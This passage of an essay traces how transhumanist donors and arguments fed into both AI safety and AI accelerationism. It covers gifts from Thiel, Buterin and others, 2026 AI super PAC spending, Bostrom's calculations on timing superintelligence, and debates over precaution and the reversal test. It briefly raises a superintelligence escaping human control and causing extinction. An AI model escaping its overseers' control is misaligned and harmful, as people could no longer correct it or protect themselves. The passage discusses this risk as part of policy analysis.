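Buterin made the largest gift. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose makers had sent it to him unasked. The institute valued the gift at $665.8 million. It probably had less to spend, because selling that much Shiba Inu would lower the price, but even a fraction of that sum would far exceed Musk's donation. Buterin has also given MIRI about $5 million. He gave $2.4 million to de Grey's SENS Research Foundation in 2018 and 1,000 ether, worth a few million dollars,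 to the Methuselah Foundation in 2021.

The FTX Future Fund was briefly a rival to all of them. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched it in February 2022, and by the end of June it had committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments, only some of which were for AI work. In November FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned, and many recipients either never got the money or faced demands to return it. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing from his customers.

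### The 2026 midterms

AI donors spent far more on the November 2026 American elections than anyone is known to have given to the transhumanist organisations of the 2000s. AI super PACs put $79 million into 68 House and Senate races, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the total at $250 million when the cryptocurrency industry's committees are included.

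The larger AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single federal law that would override stricter state ones. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from White's spending tracker, reports that the network has received $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million directly across 50 races. Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. Those three households supplied about 93% of the money.

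The network told reporters in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The lower figure is more useful for tracing who gave money because its donors are named.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It had spent $23.3 million in 14 races by 22 October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, and its final total will be somewhat higher. Its parent, Public First Action, is another nonprofit that can keep its donors private. By the end of June, it said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). So the safety side was not obviously poorer, though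 a much larger share of its money came from undisclosed donors.

Anthropic, the best-known donor, gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the group from spending its donations on elections. This condition matters less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's lobbying and advertising can free other money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the super PACs $1 million in May, and five of his employees gave about $2.2 million in June. One of them, Jan Leike, who had spent time at Bostrom's institute, gave $400,000.

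AI developers and a few leading individuals had donated over $180 million to the industry's super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That total counts donations, including those for advocacy between elections, so it does not conflict with the $79 million that super PACs spent on candidates.

Over a quarter of the $79 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him in the Democratic primary, its only spending against any candidate. Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million, but $13.2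 million fits the combined $21.3 million that Sledge found in the federal records. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future had copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily against a few critics in 2024 to keep other politicians quiet. The method needs clear victories. Before the primary, Leicht warned in *Failing the Future* that Bores might well lose and the lesson would still be unclear, because Bores had used the attacks to raise his profile and his opponents' spending had attracted more money to his side. Lasher's win made the lesson even less clear, because a politician could not avoid Bores's fate by copying Lasher.

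The AI networks then grew cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's main exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent $5.2 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) found that most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. AI money may have had little to do with those losses, since Democrats won both houses of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the Democratic victory partly to anger about data centres.

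Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter a distraction (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

### Did transhumanist money build AI safety?

The table lists gifts, not investments, except where it says otherwise. "None known" means no known major gift.

| Donor | Enhancement or life extension | AI causes | Camp in 2026 |
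|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation | About $1.6 million to the Singularity Institute | Hostile to AI safety |
| Elon Musk | None known; invests in Neuralink | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute; up to $45 million to OpenAI | Runs an AI company; signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | None known | $30 million to OpenAI; $55 million to the Georgetown centre; many other grants | AI safety |
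| Jaan Tallinn | None known | $51 million in 2024, including other existential risks | AI safety |
| Vitalik Buterin | $2.4 million to SENS; a few million to the Methuselah Foundation | $665.8 million on paper to the Future of Life Institute; about $5 million to MIRI | "Defensive" acceleration |
| FTX Future Fund | None known | Part of $132 million committed | Closed in 2022 |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | None known | $25 million each to Leading the Future | Accelerationist |
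| Greg and Anna Brockman | None known | $25 million to Leading the Future | Funded the accelerationist network; no second gift planned |
| Anthropic, Amodei and staff | None known | $20 million to Public First Action; about $3.2 million to its super PACs | AI safety |

The claim that transhumanist money built AI safety is reasonable for the years before 2014. Thiel supported Yudkowsky's institute when few other rich people would have considered it. At Oxford, a European Union grant to study enhancement partly funded Bostrom's staff. That grant also helped build AI safety, but it came from a public body that was not trying to create posthumans.

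The claim is much weaker after 2014. Moskovitz and Tuna came to AI through global health, and Tallinn came through worry about extinction. Buterin is the exception, since he funds both life extension and AI safety and sees no conflict between them. But his large gift came in 2021, and it enlarged a field that already had institutes, conferences and research teams at the leading companies.

Buterin's gift also shows that the camps do not divide neatly. He supports radical life extension and gave the Future of Life Institute most of its wealth. The institute later gave a platform to Bannon, whose programme employs an editor to attack transhumanism, though Buterin did not choose the speakers. Buterin calls his own position "d/acc". He argues that people should speed up technologies that protect them, such as vaccines and secure software, while being wary of those that favour attackers or concentrate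 power.

### Did it build both sides?

The gifts offer little support for the second claim, that transhumanist money also built accelerationism. Andreessen and Horowitz made their fortunes in software and venture capital, and Thiel is not among the main donors that Citation Needed lists for Leading the Future. The claim has more support if investments count too. Thiel was DeepMind's first large backer, and Sam Altman put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that hopes to add ten years to healthy life. But investors expect a return, and many people buy shares in biotechnology companies without having any view on human enhancement.

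Donors worried about AI safety appear to have helped pay for both sides. OpenAI began as a charity. Musk gave it less than $45 million, by OpenAI's account, and Open Philanthropy gave its $30 million in the hope of influencing how OpenAI handled risk. In 2025, OpenAI co-founder Brockman and his wife became two of the biggest donors to the campaign against state AI laws. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and FTX invested $500 million in the company the next year. Anthropic and its employees now pay for much of the opposing campaign.

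### Small early gifts

Thiel's donations to the Singularity Institute were small compared with later spending. In 2024, Tallinn gave away about thirty times as much as Thiel gave the institute in total. The two networks' spending on Bores's primary was about thirteen times Thiel's total.

A donation's size is a poor measure of its influence when a field has almost no other income. Thiel's money helped pay Yudkowsky while he wrote the essays that became the basis of LessWrong. Tallinn read some of those essays in 2009 and arranged to meet Yudkowsky. If the essays persuaded him, his donations since then are partly a result of Thiel's early ones.

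The field's largest funder followed a similar path, but more reluctantly. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012 and advised against donating to it. In 2016 he made AI risk a priority, and he acknowledged that people in that circle had helped change his mind.

Thiel doesn't deserve all the credit for this. The Atkinses had funded Yudkowsky's work for years before Thiel did, and another donor might have stepped in if Thiel had refused. Arguments persuaded Tallinn and Karnofsky, so the later money is linked to the early money more through shared ideas than through direct succession from one group of donors to the next. The early donors mattered because they supported a few writers long enough for richer people to read their work.

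### Thiel's break

Thiel stopped supporting MIRI during the 2010s and has since criticized it harshly. He has said that the people he once funded turned from transhumanists into something like Luddites. In private lectures on the Antichrist in 2025, he described a modern version of the figure as someone who wants to stop all science, and gave Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. The Washington Post reported the remarks from recordings.

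Thiel continued to support enhancement after he gave up on AI safety. In a June 2025 interview with The New York Times, he complained that transhumanism aimed to change too little, and his venture fund has backed embryo ranking. Yudkowsky wants smarter humans too. Thiel had funded Yudkowsky's institute when it promised to bring about the Singularity safely. He withdrew as its leaders came to think that nobody could yet do so, even though he and they still shared many hopes about the human body.

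## The cost of delay, from life extension to superintelligence

One argument is easier to trace than most from the enhancement debates to the AI debates, because Bostrom wrote it down at each stage. The argument is that every day a new technology is delayed, people die whom it might have saved. Transhumanists first used it about ageing. Bostrom later applied it to the whole future of humanity and then to superintelligence, and he reached nearly opposite conclusions in 2003 and 2026.

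### Counting the dead

Aubrey de Grey made the simplest form of the argument in 2006, when he put curing ageing ahead of feeding the starving. In the text, which Gleiberman quotes, he wrote that over 100,000 people died each day from causes that essentially never kill the young, and estimated that a cure would add more healthy years than food would. His calculation leaves out the probability that a donation will help. Buying food for a hungry person very probably does, but giving money to ageing research may not bring the cure forward by even an hour.

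*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) presents the death toll from ageing as a story. A dragon demands 10,000 people a day, and later 100,000, and the king's officials devote themselves to running the trains that deliver them. When engineers propose a missile, the king's adviser on morality objects that the finitude of life is a blessing and that killing the dragon would undermine human dignity. Bostrom took the adviser's phrases mostly verbatim from living writers, and his footnote cites a 2003 essay by Leon Kass. After twelve years the missile kills the dragon, and the king weeps because he could have started sooner. Bostrom draws the moral that if a cure for ageing came in 25 years instead of 24, more people than the population of Canada would die in the extra year, at about 70 a minute.

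Even in the fable, Bostrom sometimes favours delay. A week before the planned launch, the chief engineer offers to fire early, which would save 700,000 people. The king refuses and orders her to recheck everything, because a miss would set the project back about four years. At 100,000 deaths a day, four years is 146 million lives, so the extra week was worth it if the checks cut the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point. But a miss in the fable only means more delay, because the people who can build another missile survive.

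### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had already considered a failure from which nobody recovers, but he began with the case for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. He estimated that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. That would be enough to simulate 10³⁸ people at a time. If each of them lives about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that simulated people count, he repeated the estimate with 10 billion biological humans per star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

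If delay were the only concern, a utilitarian should drop almost everything else to speed up technology. Bostrom then added the possibility that humanity goes extinct and never settles space. Suppose a spacefaring civilisation would last a billion years. Each year of delay would lose a billionth of its value, while cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would gain a hundredth, enough to make up for 10 million years of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom wrote that a one-point reduction would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Nobody is proposing to delay AI for that long, so on this reckoning reducing extinction risk always takes priority over avoiding delay.

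The arguments for speed and safety, which Gleiberman calls "two seemingly incongruent paths", rest on the same calculation. If the future could be vast, every second of delay wastes a great deal, but a small chance of losing that future entirely is far worse. Later writers mostly kept the argument about losing the future. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase to support longtermism typically mean the loss from extinction or a failed expansion, not the cost of delay that Bostrom's subtitle refers to.

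Most of the lives in this calculation belong to people who do not exist yet, unlike the dragon's victims. Bostrom addressed that difference in his last section, on "person-affecting" utilitarians, who care about people who exist or will exist anyway and see no loss in a happy person never being born. For them, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a huge disaster but one comparable to world poverty or disease. Bostrom added that some living people might survive to enjoy the distant future if technology came quickly enough. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, a comparison Bostrom did not make until 23 years later.

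### Why a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long to delay superintelligence, counting only people alive today and leaving future generations for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as digital minds and aliens. Because some 170,000 people die every day, he writes, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

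His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, which here is 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

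Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better for life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

1 − x > 40/1,400 ≈ 0.029

x < 0.971

A successful launch of superintelligence multiplies the remaining lifespan by 35, so a one-in-35 chance of success is enough to break even on expected lifespan. The highest acceptable risk of failure depends heavily on that multiple. If superintelligence added only 20 years to a remaining 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

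A longer average life does not make a gamble acceptable, and Bostrom doesn't claim it does. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately.

### How long to wait for safety

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom supposes that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Let p be the current risk, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ the yearly chance of dying before the launch, which is 1/40. A little more waiting removes risk at the rate r × p. It also costs lives at the rate m₀, and those deaths matter to the extent that the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − p. Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal. Bostrom's exact solution also credits people with the years they live while they wait, using m₁, the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch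 (1/1,400):

launch when p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table works out this formula for three speeds of safety progress.

| Yearly cut in risk | Highest risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

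The most disturbing result is in the top row, where safety work barely helps. Most people alive today would die before waiting made much difference, so the formula favours launching at a 50% risk of extinction. When safety work goes quickly, a wait of a few years is enough. The wait is long when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but real.

A commenter on Bostrom's LessWrong post, also titled *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. It is, but it hardly affects the timing, which depends mainly on how fast people are dying now. Replacing 1,400 years with a million moves the middle threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%.

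Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. Take a starting risk of 50% and a 10% yearly cut, where the basic wait is 9.4 years:

- Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before makes the distant centuries less attractive, and the wait grows to 11.3 years.
- If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. However good that life becomes, the wait never drops below about 3.6 years, because people still have to survive the launch to enjoy it.
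- If extra years also become less valuable the more of them a person has, the wait rises again to between eight and nine years. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from health economics. At that strength, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much.

Bostrom reaches his final advice by dropping the assumption that safety research progresses steadily. Before anyone has built AGI, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown. A month's delay just after AGI arrives therefore improves safety more than a month's delay beforehand. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift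 to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, researchers run repeated safety tests and use the results to decide when to launch. The king in the fable followed a similar plan, hurrying for twelve years and then using the last week for checks.

Bostrom's plan to pause before deploying an AGI assumes that the system is fairly safe while it waits, which one LessWrong commenter did not find credible. The plan also requires a government or developer that is able to pause. Bostrom is wary of government bans, which might become permanent, push AI work into the military or require repressive enforcement. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take precautions. But he estimates that lead at a few months, so competition could make the pause much shorter than is optimal in his own model.

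### Future people, consent and unequal stakes

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper abhorrent, although he names Bostrom as one of the strongest influences on his thinking about AI. He objects most to the paper's omission of future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that Bostrom was only exploring a single moral view.

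Bostrom gave more or less the modest answer on LessWrong. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament" of competing theories. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live millennia from now. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. Bostrom's defence is reasonable for a philosophy paper, and his title mentions "existing people". But his conclusion states the surgery comparison without limiting it to existing people, so Häggström's complaint has some force.

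The critic's distinction changes the result a great deal. Another commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to almost eleven years, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%. The case for launching within months therefore holds only if people give future generations almost no weight.

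The same gap appears in a footnote to the paper, where Bostrom writes that his risk figure could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous, yet it leaves survivors who could have children. When a commenter raised this, Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that a lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. Both points are fair, but neither explains why extinction should count for no more than the deaths it involves.

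Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. Bostrom answered a similar objection on LessWrong by saying that although a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, someone else can still analyse the options. That defends the analysis, but the comparison with surgery is appealing largely because the patient risks only his own life. A vote would not fully solve the problem either, since the majority could risk the lives of those who voted no, or impose a delay on people who will die waiting.

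Under the formula, the risk a person should accept depends on how long they have left to live. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with eight years left should accept a launch at a 54% risk, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a society that prioritizes the worst off should therefore move faster.

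This assumes that such people want the much longer lives in the model. Bostrom rejects the view that a life is like a cup, full at about seventy. He thinks it confuses old age with the illnesses that usually come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but the researchers didn't ask them about living for centuries. A LessWrong commenter observed that many religious and conservative people find biological immortality repellent, so Kass's objection to the dragon's death has become a dispute over one of the model's inputs.

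### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a long and healthy life. One commenter thought a third outcome more likely than Bostrom allows, in which powerful people align an AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that machines better than humans at everything would remove the economic reason for servitude, though not the danger of cruelty. The 97% ceiling falls if some outcomes are worse than death. Even without cruelty, it also falls if only a few people benefit. Suppose a successful launch gives 1,400 years to one person in twenty and leaves everyone else with 40. The average is then 108 years, and the ceiling drops to 63%.

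Several commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only escape from ageing. Bostrom does model death rates falling for other reasons, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. He replied that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a slower pace, but he doubted that either would help enough people soon, since hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and research on ageing has been slow. He also worried that a war or an engineered pandemic might come first.

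On Bostrom's figures, if ordinary medicine raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 120, the wait in the earlier example, with a 50% starting risk and a 10% yearly cut in that risk, would roughly double, from 9.4 years to 19. De Grey's programme and a long pause in AI would then support each other, because people who are not about to die have more time to wait. Vitalik Buterin has funded both ageing research and AI safety, which is consistent on these figures, whether or not he had this reasoning in mind.

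### The same argument in opposite camps

Bostrom raised the conflict between speed and safety in 2003 and cited that paper when he returned to the subject in 2026, so the line of descent in his own work is direct. The longtermists who quote "Astronomical Waste" borrowed its case for safety and acknowledged the source. It is harder to show that accelerationists took their argument from the enhancement debates. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI amounts to murder closely resembles de Grey's, but he credits neither de Grey nor Bostrom, and anyone who has lost a relative to cancer could arrive at the same thought independently. The link is clearer for Max More, who has opposed death from ageing since his Extropian days and now cites those deaths as a reason not to stop AI.

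But someone who starts from this argument could end up in either camp. Häggström and Bostrom both think superintelligence might kill everyone, but would extend life enormously if it didn't. They disagree about whether people who haven't been born yet should count. Philosophers were arguing about that question before transhumanists or AI companies existed.

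## Precaution, human dignity and fair access as inherited arguments

Bostrom recorded how his views on delay changed, so that argument is easy to follow from the 2000s to the present. Several other arguments in the AI dispute resemble ones from the enhancement debates. They are harder to trace because different people often made the earlier and later versions, and some AI safety advocates now make arguments that transhumanists once attacked.

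### Joy's "relinquishment" and the call to prohibit superintelligence

In the autumn of 1998, Ray Kurzweil gave part of his next book to Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. One passage described people relying on machines for more and more decisions, until turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy saw some merit in the passage before learning that Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had written it.

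*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) took the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec seriously but drew the opposite conclusion. Joy thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were dangerous in a new way because their products might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories. Eric Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of nanomachines, but Joy feared that it might attack living things, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He saw only one realistic option, which he called relinquishment: limiting dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

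Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by an international treaty in 1972. This is weaker evidence than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, with no treaty inspectors to catch it. Joy did see that enforcement would be difficult. Companies would be developing these technologies for profit, so inspectors would need access to trade secrets, and engineers would need the courage to report their employers.

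The 2023 open letter on AI asked for only a six-month pause. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. This is narrower than Joy's proposal, since it covers one product instead of three fields and sets conditions for lifting the ban. It may also be easier to enforce, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. In that respect AI looks more like the nuclear technology of 1945 than the technology Joy feared. Training methods that need fewer chips and less electricity would make enforcement harder.

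Later calls to slow or ban AI seem to have arrived independently at a position like Joy's. Leading transhumanists knew his proposal and rejected it. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Yudkowsky came to favour a ban about two decades later because he had lost hope of solving alignment in time, a reason that did not depend on Joy's essay. Until recently, slowing AI down was unpopular even among people worried about it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which appeared shortly before the 2023 letter, lists the usual objections, including that slowing down is futile and that fast progress might be safer. The only clear borrowing here is by Joy, who openly took his forecasts from transhumanists.

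### Differential technological development and d/acc

Bostrom (2003) answered Joy in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which the World Transhumanist Association published. He repeated four objections to a ban:

- Governments had no realistic prospect of enforcing it worldwide.
- It would sacrifice enormous benefits.
- The poorest people might accept more risk in return for better lives.
- It could increase the danger, by delaying protective technologies and weakening those who obeyed it.

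As an alternative, he proposed "differential technological development", a phrase he had introduced the year before. It means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing harmful ones and speeding up those that protect against them. In biology, for example, this would mean speeding up work on vaccines and sensors and slowing the development of ways to turn germs into weapons.

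Bostrom thought superintelligence was especially worth promoting. It could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not make superintelligence safer, so he preferred that superintelligence be developed first. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 1999. The argument that some technologies should be developed before others can therefore justify speeding up superintelligence, which many people who use the argument now want to delay.

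Vitalik Buterin introduced "d/acc" in a November 2023 essay, where he wrote that the "d" could stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential". The word "differential" is good evidence of borrowing, because Bostrom and his readers had used it for two decades, while neighbouring movements could have supplied the other three terms. Buterin had also been giving money to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for years, so he had plenty of chances to come across it.

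However, Buterin changed which technologies the rule favours. Bostrom's list of technologies to pursue vigorously included surveillance, because it would make regulations easier to enforce. Buterin is wary of anything that concentrates power, as surveillance usually does. Both versions also require telling protective technologies from harmful ones, which is often impossible in advance. A model that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, and the result depends on who uses it first.

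### Who has to prove what

The dispute over precaution began in environmental policy. In 1998 a group convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network agreed on the *Wingspread Statement*. Under its precautionary principle, when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The principle also places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than the public.

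Max More proposed a rival to the precautionary principle in *The Proactionary Principle*, after a 2004 online conference of the Extropy Institute in which Kurzweil and de Grey took part. He put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. He argued that the precautionary principle assumes the worst about new technology while ignoring the harm done by restrictions and by nature. A country that bans a pesticide, for instance, may end up with less food. His examples were mostly chemicals and genetically modified crops.

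More was not quite fair to his opponents. He left out the word "fully" when he quoted the Wingspread text, which made its supporters sound willing to act on hardly any evidence. He also added an "alternative formulation" that would forbid every new technology until scientists had proved it harmless, but he named no one who held it. Few regulators could accept that rule, since nobody can prove that a technology will never hurt anyone.

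The two sides were closer on procedure. The Wingspread group wanted an open process that included affected parties and considered every alternative, "including no action". *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a revised version of More's text, added a requirement to hear all potentially affected parties and to consider alternatives, "including no action". The main remaining disagreement was over who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

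AI campaigners now disagree, as people did in the enhancement debates, about who bears the burden of proof. Under the 2025 statement, superintelligence would be illegal until experts broadly agreed that it was safe, so the ban would stay in place if they were divided. Opponents of a pause reply that societies don't halt most new technologies, so anyone who wants a moratorium has to show that its benefits clearly outweigh its harms.

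People who accept More's rules could still disagree about whether to restrict superintelligence. He would allow restrictions when a harm is severe and reasonably likely, and he gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. Both rules favour restricting superintelligence if the chance of extinction is, say, 10%. But he also puts proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones and immediate threats ahead of distant ones, which favours leaving developers alone. The result depends on whether extinction by AI counts as hypothetical. More recommends learning by acting, which works well for pesticides, where people survive their mistakes. Nobody could learn from an extinction, which is why Bostrom had separated existential risks from others in the FAQ a year earlier.

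In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) apply both principles to fossil fuels and observe that how much certainty people demand probably also depends on their interests. A company that profits from drilling would rather act now, while residents who drink the local water would rather wait. An AI company and an illustrator whose work it can automate are in similar positions.

More's argument against precaution is inherited, since he uses much the same reasoning against an AI pause in 2026. The other side seems to have arrived independently at a position similar to that of environmentalists, whom the Extropians regarded as opponents. Neither side's argument began with human enhancement.

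### How the reversal test works

Transhumanists also tried to shift the burden of proof with psychology. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that people often oppose enhancement because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cited a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and the other with frequent interruptions, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service chose to keep what they had, as did 58% of those with poor service. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other had.

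Suppose that a safe, cheap treatment would improve everyone's memory by a tenth, and a critic says the consequences would be bad because people would hold grudges longer. The test asks whether making everyone's memory a tenth worse would be good. If the critic says no, she believes that both changes would make things worse. Writing V(m) for how well society does when average memory is m, she believes that

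V(1.1m) < V(m) and V(0.9m) < V(m)

Someone who thinks that both more and less memory would be worse is claiming that human memory is already near a local optimum. That would be a coincidence, because at most levels a small change in one direction would be an improvement. She therefore has to explain why human memory is an exception. If she can't, Bostrom and Ord conclude that status quo bias probably influenced her.

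Bostrom and Ord found a real example in *Beyond Therapy*. The President's Council on Bioethics had worried about the effects of much longer lives, but said it would not favour shortening lives either. It also denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord replied that if the Council thought both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, it needed to explain why.

Critics can sometimes meet the challenge. For example, evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size, and making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing doors and clothes for no obvious benefit. Michael Sandel may pass the test outright, because he seems to think parents already have too much control over their children and would be glad if they had less.

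Bostrom and Ord added a second test for critics who appeal to risk or the burdens of change. In their example, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors offset the damage with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison clears, and people start to become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put the poison back. Bostrom and Ord infer that the therapy would have been worth having even without the poison.

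Among others, they criticized Kean Birch, whom they quote as arguing that raising every child's intelligence would benefit nobody, since no child would gain an advantage over the others. Birch replied in *Neoliberalising Bioethics* (2008), using the word "economistic" in the subtitle to describe this style of reasoning.

### Whether the test applies to superintelligence

An AI enthusiast could ask pause campaigners whether they would like today's machines to be less capable. Many would say yes, passing the first test as easily as Sandel. The second test gives the same result. If a worldwide fault disabled half of all AI chips and engineers made up the loss with better software, some campaigners would be happy to leave the chips broken even once they could be repaired. Their position may be mistaken, but it isn't a bias towards the status quo.

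Other campaigners would keep today's AI and stop there. They would have to justify that stopping point, but Bostrom and Ord make this easier by conceding in a footnote that their reversal test is less decisive for very large changes. If height represents how good an outcome is, a small step from a random point on a slope usually leads upwards in one direction. But a leap from today's models to superintelligence could cross several peaks and valleys, so the slope at the start is weak evidence of whether the leap would end higher or lower.

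Irreversibility matters even more. Suppose a change is equally likely to make life better by 10 units or worse by 10. If people can undo a bad result without any loss, trying the change is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 units on average. If they cannot undo it, the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, so only the reversible change is worth trying. A government could stop supplying a memory drug it regretted, but it could not count on recalling a superintelligence that had escaped its control.

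Bostrom replies in his 2026 paper that forgoing superintelligence also carries risk, because people would keep dying and other dangerous technologies would keep appearing. He and Ord made a similar argument about enhancement in 2006, saying that cleverer people might prevent disasters. This is a fair warning against treating the present as safe, but it doesn't restore the reversal test. Deciding between two risky paths requires estimates of each, and the test was supposed to help when such estimates are unavailable.

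Consent is a further difficulty, which Bostrom and Ord deliberately set aside. They discuss only consequences and leave open whether some actions are wrong whatever the results. In the FAQ, Bostrom described a world in which people could choose to remain unenhanced and have that choice respected, but nobody could opt out of a world with superintelligence. A transhumanist who takes individual choice seriously therefore has a reason to defend memory drugs and oppose the AI race. The contrast is weaker for genetic enhancement, since children don't choose their genes.

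### From access to ownership

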